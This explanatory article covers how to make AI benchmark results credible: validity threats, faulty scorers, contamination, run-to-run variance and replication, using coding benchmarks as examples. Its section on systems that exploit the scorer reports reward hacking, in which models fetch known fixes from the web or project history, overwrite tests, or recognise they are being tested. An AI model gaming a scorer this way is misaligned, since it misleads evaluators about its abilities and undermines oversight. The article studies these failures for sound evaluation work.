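# Making AI benchmark results credible: threats to validity, run-to-run variance, pre-registration, ablations and replication

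## What a benchmark score claims and four ways the claim can fail

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track progress, and companies quote the scores when they release a model. Regulators have begun to rely on them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk.

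A benchmark score is evidence for a claim about a system, usually about what it can do. That claim can be false even when the score is computed correctly. Experimental scientists faced this problem long before language models existed, and AI evaluators have borrowed much of their remedy: repeated measurement, pre-registration (a time-stamped record of the method and analysis, created before anyone sees the results), ablation (removing or changing one part of a system to see how much the result depends on it) and replication. Each remedy addresses particular errors, so it helps to know first where errors arise.

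### From a model to a score

A benchmark item is one question or task. Coding benchmarks are a useful example because their items have more parts than those of a multiple-choice test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 642 programming tasks from real open-source projects. Each item has a written instruction, a container image (a frozen copy of the project's code with the software needed to run it), a reference patch (a change to the code that solves the task), a set of hidden tests, and a verifier (the script that runs the tests and reads their output).

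The harness is the code that presents the items to a system, collects its answers and scores them. It starts the container and passes the instruction to the system as part of a prompt. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts and lets it act as an agent. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs the command in the container and feeds the output back, and the loop goes on until the agent submits a patch or the budget runs out. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. (Papers on agents often call the scaffold a "harness" as well, which makes it hard to tell whether two teams differed in what they tested or in how they graded it.)

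During the loop, the model repeatedly assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software picks one each time, usually with some randomness. A second attempt at the same item can therefore end in a different patch.

Then comes scoring. The verifier checks that certain tests which failed before the patch now pass, and that certain tests which passed before still do. An item $i$ gets $x_i = 1$ if all of them pass and $x_i = 0$ otherwise. After one complete pass through all $n$ items, which is a run, the harness averages:

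$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

A benchmark score applies to a whole configuration, which consists of the model version, prompt, scaffold, sampling settings, budget and scoring rules. Dan and colleagues therefore report their results per "system", meaning a model with a particular reasoning-effort setting in a particular scaffold.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) formalizes the gap between a benchmark score and the conclusion drawn from it. The measurement $M$ rarely implies the desired inference $I$ by itself. The inference usually also needs assumptions $A$, so that $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$. Making a result credible mostly means finding and testing those assumptions.

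### Two agents and one sentence

In an invented example, agent A solves 62% of 400 coding tasks and agent B solves 58% of the same tasks. The agents use different models and different scaffolds, and each made a single run. A report concludes that A is better at fixing software bugs.

In counts, A solved 248 tasks and B solved 232, so the conclusion rests on a lead of 16. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, separate three things that such a report tends to run together: the measurement (248 of 400), the evaluation, which interprets the measurement in its context (A does well on bugs from public code repositories), and the claim (A is better at fixing software bugs). Getting from the measurement to the claim takes at least four inferences:

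1. The 16-task lead is more than luck and would show up again if both agents repeated the tasks.
2. The lead comes from whatever the report credits for it. The sentence names no cause, but many readers will credit the model inside A.
3. When the harness counts a task as solved, the agent has fixed the bug.
4. The lead holds for bugs outside these 400.

Any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

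### Four kinds of validity

This division comes from psychology and education research. In 1957, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed two kinds of validity. Internal validity concerned whether an experimental treatment made a difference in the case at hand, and external validity concerned which populations and settings the effect would generalize to. Campbell and Julian Stanley kept these two kinds in 1963, and Thomas Cook and Campbell expanded them to four in 1979. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, gave the four their now standard definitions. They treat validity as the approximate truth of an inference. A benchmark is therefore not valid or invalid in itself, because the same 62% can support a modest conclusion but fail to support an ambitious one.

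Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether two things really vary together, which for a benchmark means whether an observed difference is more than chance variation. In the example, it fails if B happened to miss several tasks that it usually solves. A lead of this size could plausibly be due to chance. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared neighbouring entries among the top thirty on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, and found that none of the 29 pairs differed by more than chance could explain. It also found five cases in which the same scaffold with the same model appeared more than once. The scores within a case typically lay 5.4 percentage points apart, which is more than A's lead over B. Some of that difference may be real change, since the entries carry different dates and a team can improve a scaffold in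 between.

Internal validity concerns whether the stated cause produced the result. Suppose A's scaffold runs the project's own tests before submitting and tries again when they fail, while B's scaffold submits the first patch it gets. If both models ran in the same scaffold, A's lead might vanish, or B's model might score higher. Shadish and colleagues observe that any experiment tests a package of components, and an agent is such a package, since it combines a model with a scaffold.

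The effect of the scaffold on a score varies widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro (the predecessor of Dan and colleagues' benchmark) under a standardized scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, the scaffold made by the model's developer, Anthropic. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found entries that used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in nine scaffolds. These entries solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Different teams built them with different amounts of effort, so Liu and colleagues do not attribute the whole range to the scaffolds. Dan and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, testing three models in three scaffolds on the same 642 tasks. The gaps between each model's best and worst scaffold were 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points. However, the two models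 with small gaps scored at least 95% in every scaffold, which left little room for a scaffold to help.

None of this matters to a buyer who wants agent A as it stands, scaffold included. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) says evaluators should test the same models in several scaffolds if their claim is about the model, but can treat the scaffold as part of what they measure if their claim is about the deployed agent. It also estimates how closely different scaffolds agree in ranking the same models, with values near 1 meaning close agreement. The estimates range from 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the computations in published research. The low estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577, but even 0.577 would be poor grounds for ranking models from one scaffold.

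A construct is the ability or tendency that a benchmark is meant to measure, here the fixing of bugs, and construct validity concerns whether the score measures it. In the example, it can fail because wrong fixes pass the tests. Dan and colleagues found this problem in an earlier version of their benchmark. One task called for a new cache, a store of data kept for quick reuse, but the tests exercised only its error handling. A function for reading from the cache passed even though it always returned "false", and so did a function for writing to it that did nothing. If A's model writes more empty code like this than B's, then A's 248 includes bugs it did not fix. Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data, also weakens construct validity, because the score then partly reflects memory.

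External validity is whether a result holds for other items, other settings and real use. The original public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro come from 11 repositories in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript, and each task has a written specification. A working programmer may instead get two vague lines from a customer about a program in another language. Even a perfect estimate of A's expected score on these 400 fixed items (its benchmark accuracy) would not establish its expected score on the wider population of similar items (its generalized accuracy). Everyday work differs from the benchmark even more than those similar items do.

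The best-known evidence on that last step is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Project maintainers judged patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, and would not have merged roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, so the fraction may well be different for current ones. METR also does not call this a fundamental limit on capability, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

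Whether that is a failure of construct validity or of external validity depends on how the claim is worded. If "fixing a bug" means writing a patch that a maintainer would accept, the tests measure the wrong thing. If it means stopping the faulty behaviour, the tests may measure the right thing, and the finding is about whether the result carries over to a setting with maintainers. Overlaps like this are common. Eriksson and colleagues sorted about 110 publications critical of benchmarks into nine groups of problems and found that many belonged in several groups. Shadish and colleagues defend their own division on practical grounds, because it matches four questions that researchers face when they interpret a study, and each question requires different reasoning.

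They also suggest asking three questions about a threat to validity, their term for a specific reason why an inference might be wrong: how would the threat apply in this case, is there evidence that it is plausible and not merely possible, and does it work in the same direction as the observed result? The third question can quickly rule out a threat as an explanation. If B had the better scaffold, the scaffolds cannot explain why A won. Weak tests that raise both scores by the same amount make 62% and 58% too high, but they don't change which agent ranks higher.

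### Other ways of dividing validity

Readers from psychological testing will know a different scheme. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) compares the two. In psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, construct validity is the single overarching argument for an interpretation of a score, and it draws on several kinds of evidence, such as the content of the items and the score's relation to other variables. In the tradition of Campbell and Cook, construct validity is one of four parallel kinds of validity.

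AI researchers have mostly followed the psychometric side. Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity: content validity (whether the items cover the relevant cases), criterion validity (whether the score agrees with or predicts an accepted standard), construct validity, external validity, and consequential validity (the effects of using the score). Their scheme is good at showing how far a claim reaches beyond its evidence. They note that success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems supports a claim about textbook linear algebra much better than a claim about human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. But the scheme has no separate category for chance or for causes. Freiesleben and Zezulka use "internal validity" in yet another sense, to cover the conditions under which an average over the benchmark's items is a fair estimate of performance on new items from the same source.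 One such condition is a large enough sample, which Campbell's scheme would put under statistical conclusion validity.

The older four-way division is a closer fit for a claim like "A is better at fixing software bugs." The claim compares two systems, so chance needs its own category, and readers will interpret the claim as causal, so causes need one too. Construct validity can cover content and criterion validity without much loss. The division omits consequential validity, which would include whether chasing scores on coding tasks is good for the field. That is a fair question, but the answer doesn't affect how well A fixes bugs.

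### The order of the work

To support the report's claim, an evaluator should check the benchmark first, because rerunning the agents a hundred times on faulty tests only gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The evaluator should then measure how much each agent's score varies to work out how many items and runs a fair comparison needs. The next steps are to write down the method, run the comparison and use ablations to find out what produced the result. The evaluator releases the materials last but has to save them from the start.

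Variance analysis shows whether chance could explain a lead of 16 tasks, by comparing the lead with how much scores vary across reruns and different samples of tasks. Pre-registration guards against an evaluator trying several prompts, task subsets or scoring rules and reporting the one that puts A ahead. Methodologists call this freedom to choose "researcher degrees of freedom". Ablation tests the stated cause of the lead, for instance by removing the retry loop from A's scaffold. Replication tests whether the lead holds outside the original study.

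People often confuse replication with reproduction, and some fields swap the two terms. To reproduce the result, another team runs the grading code on the saved patches and checks whether it gets 248 and 232 again, which catches counting errors and gaps in the released materials. To replicate it, the team runs both agents again, or collects new tasks, and checks whether A still leads by a similar margin. If A led because of a lucky run, the result can still reproduce, because the saved patches come from that run, but it may not replicate.

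## Checking that a benchmark measures the ability it names

An evaluator can check the 400 coding tasks in roughly this order: define the ability they are meant to measure, judge whether the tasks cover it, read some of them, test the scorer, test for contamination, and compare the scores with performance in real use. Two of the most widely used coding benchmarks failed checks of this kind in 2026.

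### Defining the construct

"Fixing software bugs" could mean stopping faulty behaviour, writing a patch that maintainers would accept, or finding a fault that nobody has reported yet. An evaluator has to pick one meaning and write it down, along with what it leaves out.

Many benchmark makers don't adequately check that their benchmarks measure the abilities they name. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, drawn from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search narrowed the papers to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that presented a new benchmark or a substantial revision of an old one. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about its definitions, the source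 of its items, its scoring and its makers' claims. The team reviewed a random 46 papers twice, and agreement between the reviews was only moderate (0.524 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give), so small differences between the review's percentages mean little.

Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. About 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. Many benchmarks reused old material. The paper reports that 42.6% took at least some items from existing benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources, but elsewhere it gives 38.2% for benchmarks and exams together, so the figure is only exact to about four in ten. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any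 evidence of construct validity. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so its findings apply more to academic practice up to 2024 than to the tests that developers quote today.

Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, including its parts and its limits.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, for instance by testing separately whether a model can follow the answer format.
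3. Build a representative set of items.
4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by holding some items back.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some unrelated reason.
8. Justify construct validity, by explaining each step from the definition to the tasks, the scoring and the claim.

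The eighth recommendation is the hardest to carry out, and Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a procedure for it from educational testing. The evaluator states the intended inference, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the score, collects evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

Broader claims must meet more conditions. To claim only that A would score about 62% on more tasks from the same source, a report needs enough tasks, drawn independently and at random from one population, that played no part in building A. If the report extends the claim to other bug-fixing benchmarks, A's performance must also hold steady when the tasks or the scoring rule change. A claim about bug fixing in general requires tasks that represent its main varieties and a score that reflects success at it. A buyer who wants to choose an agent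 by its score also needs that score to reflect how much good patches would help the buyer's own work and bad ones would harm it.

Concluding from poor results that something cannot be predicted also requires assumptions. In one contest, every model did badly at predicting events in the lives of young people, and some concluded that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that this follows only if the models were diverse enough and the data contained every relevant predictor, and a small sample could also explain the result. The same caution applies when every agent fails the same coding task, because the task may be impossible.

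### Judging whether the items cover the construct

A benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger set that its makers could have used. In Bean and colleagues' review, 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on whatever data was at hand, and another 27.0% did so in part. Such data can distort a score in ways that are hard to see. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so success on it would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

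Benchmark makers sometimes skew the sample on purpose. ImageNet, the image recognition benchmark that dominated computer vision in the 2010s, has 1,000 classes, and 120 of them are dog breeds. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that its makers wanted classes that are hard to tell apart. As a result, a model that is especially good at recognizing dog breeds scores higher than its general ability warrants.

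The research group Epoch AI describes the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a small set of well-known repositories. There are twelve repositories, all Python projects. In METR's sample of the benchmark, the original human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average.

A simple check is to sort the 400 tasks by programming language, project, size of fix and type of bug, then do the same for a sample of the bugs that the claim is about. If the sample includes kinds of bug that the tasks don't, the evaluator can add tasks or narrow the claim to one that is less impressive but much easier to defend, such as "A is better at fixing small, well-described bugs in popular Python projects."

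### Reading a sample of items and answers

Someone has to read a task's instruction, reference patch and hidden tests side by side to check whether the task makes sense, because tables can't show this.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how many problems such checks can find, even in a benchmark that experts have already cleaned. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. In February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of faulty tests and contamination.

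The evidence on faulty tests comes from 138 tasks that o3, one of OpenAI's older models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. In one of these, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the task description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description doesn't mention. One of these tasks describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three bugs.

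OpenAI picked these 138 tasks because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark's own faults could account for a large part of the remaining 19.1%. Examining failures like these is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but not to estimate how often wrong patches pass.

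OpenAI recommended that other developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 to be broken. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The defects included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, and tests that check too little to catch incomplete fixes.

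The best models had meanwhile reached 80.3% on those tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes came from tests that check too little. When a model meets an unstated requirement, it may have guessed, remembered the answer from training, or looked it up during the test.

Reading all 400 tasks in the example would be best, but if 5% of them are faulty, a random sample of 60 will include at least one faulty task about 96% of the time. The evaluator should add to this sample the tasks that every agent fails and those that only weak agents pass, since both patterns often indicate a fault. The people reading the tasks should not know which agent passed which task. An evaluator who looks for faults only among A's failures and removes the faulty tasks will raise A's score whether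 or not A deserves it.

### Testing the scorer

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates two conditions that an agent benchmark has to meet. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. This condition fails if a shortcut lets an agent without the ability complete the task, or if an agent with the ability can't complete it. Outcome validity means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. This condition fails if the scorer passes an incomplete task or rejects a completed one.

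Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. The researchers also measured how much a fault could change a score on several benchmarks, including CVE-Bench, which they revised separately.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Measured effect |
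|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Serve customers, using tools | Doing nothing counts as success on requests that an agent should refuse | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Build software features | Agents can overwrite the tests | A score of 100% is possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | Test inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
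| WebArena | Use websites | The scorer ignores surplus text, and an AI judge accepts empty answers | Scores overstated by 1.4 to 5.2% |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Operate a web browser | Live websites changed after release, so the scorer looks for page elements that no longer exist | One agent's score understated by 28 points |
| CVE-Bench | Attack vulnerable web applications | For one type of attack, a command in a log counts as success even if it never ran | Scores overstated by 32.5 points |

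These figures describe the benchmarks as they stood in 2025. The τ-bench result is the most striking because a do-nothing agent beat a real agent built on GPT-4o. The benchmark sensibly includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, but the scorer only checked that the booking records had not changed. On these requests, an agent that did no work got the same score as one that understood the ticket rules.

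Testing the scorer on submissions whose correct grade was already known would have exposed most of these faults. An empty submission and one that lists every possible answer should both fail, and the reference solution should pass. That last test is worth running on one's own machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the group runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its own infrastructure. Plausible wrong answers can also expose weak tests. For example, a common neural network function turns every negative number into zero, so a test that uses only negative inputs will also pass a program that always returns zero.

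People should also grade some of the work. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, tells evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that choosing automated scoring can skew an evaluation towards abilities that are easy to score by machine. If the scorer is a language model, its judgments can vary between runs, which adds to the variation in the score.

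A little algebra shows what scorer errors do to a comparison. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, $a$ the share of its failures that the scorer passes, and $b$ the share of its successes that the scorer fails. The expected score is

$$s = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for both agents, the gap between their expected scores is the real gap multiplied by $(1-a-b)$. As long as $a+b$ is below 1, these errors make A's lead look smaller than it is but can't reverse it. Unequal errors are more serious because they can create a lead when the agents have the same ability. Suppose both agents really solve 56% of the tasks and the scorer never fails a correct patch. If it passes 14% of A's wrong patches but only 5% of B's, the scores come out at 62% and 58%, as in the example. The evaluator therefore needs human grades for a sample of each agent's work, because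 a single error rate for the whole benchmark would miss this difference.

### Systems that exploit the scorer

Scorer errors are more likely to affect systems unequally when one system looks for them. Reward hacking means getting credit without doing the intended task. On coding benchmarks, it usually means looking up the known fix, which is possible because the tasks come from bugs that someone repaired years ago.

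In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, of the coding-tool company Cursor, used an AI auditor to read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the published fix from the web or from project history left in the test environment. With both routes closed, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

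Retrieved fixes account for about 55 points of Opus's original 87.1, but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer look them up. It therefore seems able to pass most of the tasks where it had copied the answer without copying. This makes the share of exploited passes a poor measure of how inflated a score is. A rerun under stricter conditions is a better measure, though an imperfect one, because the model could have seen a fix in training and cutting off the web may also hinder legitimate work.

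Newer models do not always exploit benchmarks more often than older ones. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing attempts on five agent benchmarks. They counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed a concrete exploit, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. On 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the compared models had all passed, the violation rate rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. It then fell to 11% of 36 tasks for Fable 5.1. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work at a command line, the reported rates for successive models stayed between about 1% and 13%.

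Luo and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive, because the models did not all have the same access to the web and to project history. Their labels come mainly from language models. As a check, two of the researchers independently sorted 39 attempts into three categories. They agreed on 31, and the automated labels matched theirs on all 31. The sample is small, but the difference between 73% and 11% is far too large for labelling errors of that order to explain. An exploit rate measured on one model is therefore weak evidence about the rate on another.

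Developers have started to address this problem before publishing scores. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from the company Poolside, states that all four agent benchmarks it uses were open to this kind of cheating. Poolside removed the leaked project history from the test environments, ran an AI judge over its evaluation runs, checked the results by hand, and found no significant reward hacking.

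*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, was built with defences against submissions that earn credit without doing the work. Its makers tested their own scorer with such submissions. The scorer rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs. Some tasks rely on public test suites, whose answers an agent could copy into its program, so the scorer also uses altered versions of those tests with answers no agent has seen.

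Repairs to a benchmark also need testing. Luo and colleagues describe a patch that blocked the exploit they had recorded but left the same protected information reachable by another route. Replaying the old exploit would have made the problem look solved, so they run agents again on the repaired task and audit the new passes by the original standard. After their final patches, no attempt reached the protected information and they judged every pass legitimate, though they have done this for only three cases on two benchmarks.

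### Testing for contamination

A system may also have learned a benchmark's answers during training. This was OpenAI's second reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified. To test for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 try to extract details of each task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so a separate judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

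Verbatim recall is very good evidence that a model has seen an item. But a failure to recall proves little, since a model can learn something useful from a solution without being able to recite it. Recall also doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score. OpenAI gives examples but no count of affected tasks. Its best evidence of an effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentions an unstated parameter and guesses which version of the software introduced it. This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than OpenAI's claim that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect real improvement in software development.

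Evaluators have three ways to measure or avoid the effect, and each has a different blind spot.

Evaluators can rewrite existing items, changing names, numbers or wording so that a memorized answer no longer works. *Multi-step SWE* applies this idea to the scorer by altering the tests. Each rewritten item can be compared with its original, so a drop in score is fairly direct evidence of memorization, as long as the rewriting didn't make the item harder. A model that scores equally well on both versions isn't reciting, but it may still have learned the method from the published solution, which rewriting can't detect.

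Researchers can check for contamination by writing new items after the models have finished training, using the same procedure as for the old ones. An early test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems from 2021. Models scored significantly lower on new problems written in the same style, and Bean and colleagues conclude that contamination had probably helped raise scores over the years. The result comes from an earlier generation of models, but researchers still use the method.

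Fresh items, however, may differ from the old ones in unintended ways. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did 11 to 14% worse on the new images. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the images, rather than to researchers having tuned their models to the old test set over the years. Such tuning should have made the gap at least as large for later models, but it was smaller. A drop on fresh items is consistent with either explanation, and checking which models drop the most can help distinguish them.

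The remaining option is a sequestered test set, which the organisers keep private and run themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme that does this, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models for NIST to test (NIST, 2026). NIST will publish the scores with measures of uncertainty. The initial tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page. The programme launched with those three tests and results from a single model, so it can't yet show how far private and public scores differ.

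Sequestering test items prevents exposure rather than measuring it, for future models as well as current ones, but it also stops outsiders from checking the items. OpenAI's audits found hundreds of faulty tasks in public benchmarks, and the same faults would go unnoticed for longer in a private one. The organisers therefore have to check the items themselves or give auditors access to do it.

### Comparing scores with real use

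A benchmark can pass every check described so far and still be a poor measure of performance on ordinary work. The direct test is to have people who do that work review the system's output. METR's study of merge decisions is a good model. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any contribution. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged in the past. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. To avoid counting ordinary disagreement between reviewers against the agents, METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

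After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's coding standards, and others because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, which are failures under almost any definition of bug fixing. METR also found signs that acceptance was improving more slowly than the automated score, but it treats this as weak evidence because the result changes with the choice of models.

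METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automated tests. To check this, it had maintainers review failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for one issue. OpenAI found that at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks have serious faults, most of them tests that reject correct work. Both findings can be right, even though METR's rate is lower, because one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. METR also checked only whether the patches it had were good, while OpenAI asked whether a correct patch could fail.

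The equivalent for the report on A and B would be for maintainers to review both agents' patches blind, mixed with human patches. This review could reverse the ranking. If maintainers accepted half of A's 248 passing patches and 60% of B's 232, A would have 124 acceptable fixes and B 139.

These checks assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in real use, but some systems can tell the two apart. Jain describes an agent that could not reproduce an old bug because the software in the test environment dated from after the repair. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats such recognition as a threat to external validity, because the cues that reveal a test are unlikely to be present in real use. It asks evaluators to report whenever a model mentions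 that it is in a test. However, a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure that.

An agent's recognition that it is being evaluated weakens some claims more than others. If the agent solves a task honestly, it can solve that task, whatever it believed about the situation. It is less certain that the agent would make the same effort for a customer. Claims about restraint are weakened most, because an agent that doesn't tamper with the tests during an evaluation it has recognized gives only weak evidence that it would leave them alone elsewhere.

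### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

Much of this can be answered, because the report on A and B depends only on which agent ranks higher, and that ranking can stay the same on new data even when every score changes.

The evidence is strongest for image recognition. Models scored lower on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet but ranked in the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite similar results from two newer image datasets, LAIONet and ImageNot. Six well-known learning algorithms also improved scores on ImageNot by about as much as on ImageNet. Another study compared 16 models on ImageNet and on other image tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe its rankings as almost perfectly preserved, but they report a correlation of only 0.55, rising to 0.86 for large datasets. They conclude that a better ImageNet score is a fair sign of a better image classifier, but that the score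 does not show a model's error rate on image classification in general.

A coding benchmark also provides some support. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced harder tasks on code meant to be new to the models, and the same four leading models ranked highest, with considerably lower scores.

This evidence has limits that matter for A and B. Much of it concerns models that differ greatly in ability, such as computer vision models from successive years. Their ranking can hold even when the test changes a lot, but smaller differences are more fragile. When experts relabelled ImageNet's pictures to allow several correct labels for each one, the models stayed in the same order but the gaps between them shrank.

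The image classifiers also could not look up the answers. When systems can, and some do it more than others, rankings may change. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of similar coding tasks in several programming languages, Jain found that Composer 2.5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% under the standard conditions. When the systems could not access the known fixes, Opus 4.6 led by 76.1% to 71.6%. Composer's original lead was 2.8 points, not much smaller than A's lead over B.

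## Measuring how much a score varies

Agent A's 62% comes from one run. If the evaluator repeated the run, A would probably solve a slightly different number of the same 400 tasks. The score would also change if the evaluator swapped in similar tasks, reworded the prompt or gave the containers less memory. To measure each kind of variation, the evaluator changes one part of the setup, keeps the rest fixed and records how much the score changes.

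| Source of variation | How to vary it | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Collect new tasks, or repeatedly redraw a set of 400 from the existing ones, allowing repeats | The claim covers more than these tasks |
| Sampling | Repeat the run with nothing changed | Always |
| Prompt wording | Rewrite the instructions, keeping the task and answer format the same | The claim is not about one prompt |
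| Automated judge | Have several models grade the same answers | A model does the grading |
| Hardware and time limits | Change the memory, machines, deadline or time of day | Other teams will run the system on different equipment |
| Training seed | Train the model again with different random numbers | The claim is about a training method |

The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices made in training, such as the order of the training data. It doesn't matter for a claim about agent A, whose model is already trained. But for a claim that a new training method produces better coding agents, one trained model is a sample of one, because running it a hundred times can't show how a second model trained the same way with a different seed would score.

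### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

Evaluators often try to remove sampling variation by setting the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, to 0. The software then always takes the token with the highest computed score (greedy decoding), so the same prompt should always produce the same text. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists benchmark evaluation and grading by AI judges among the jobs that rely on this assumption, and explains why it is false.

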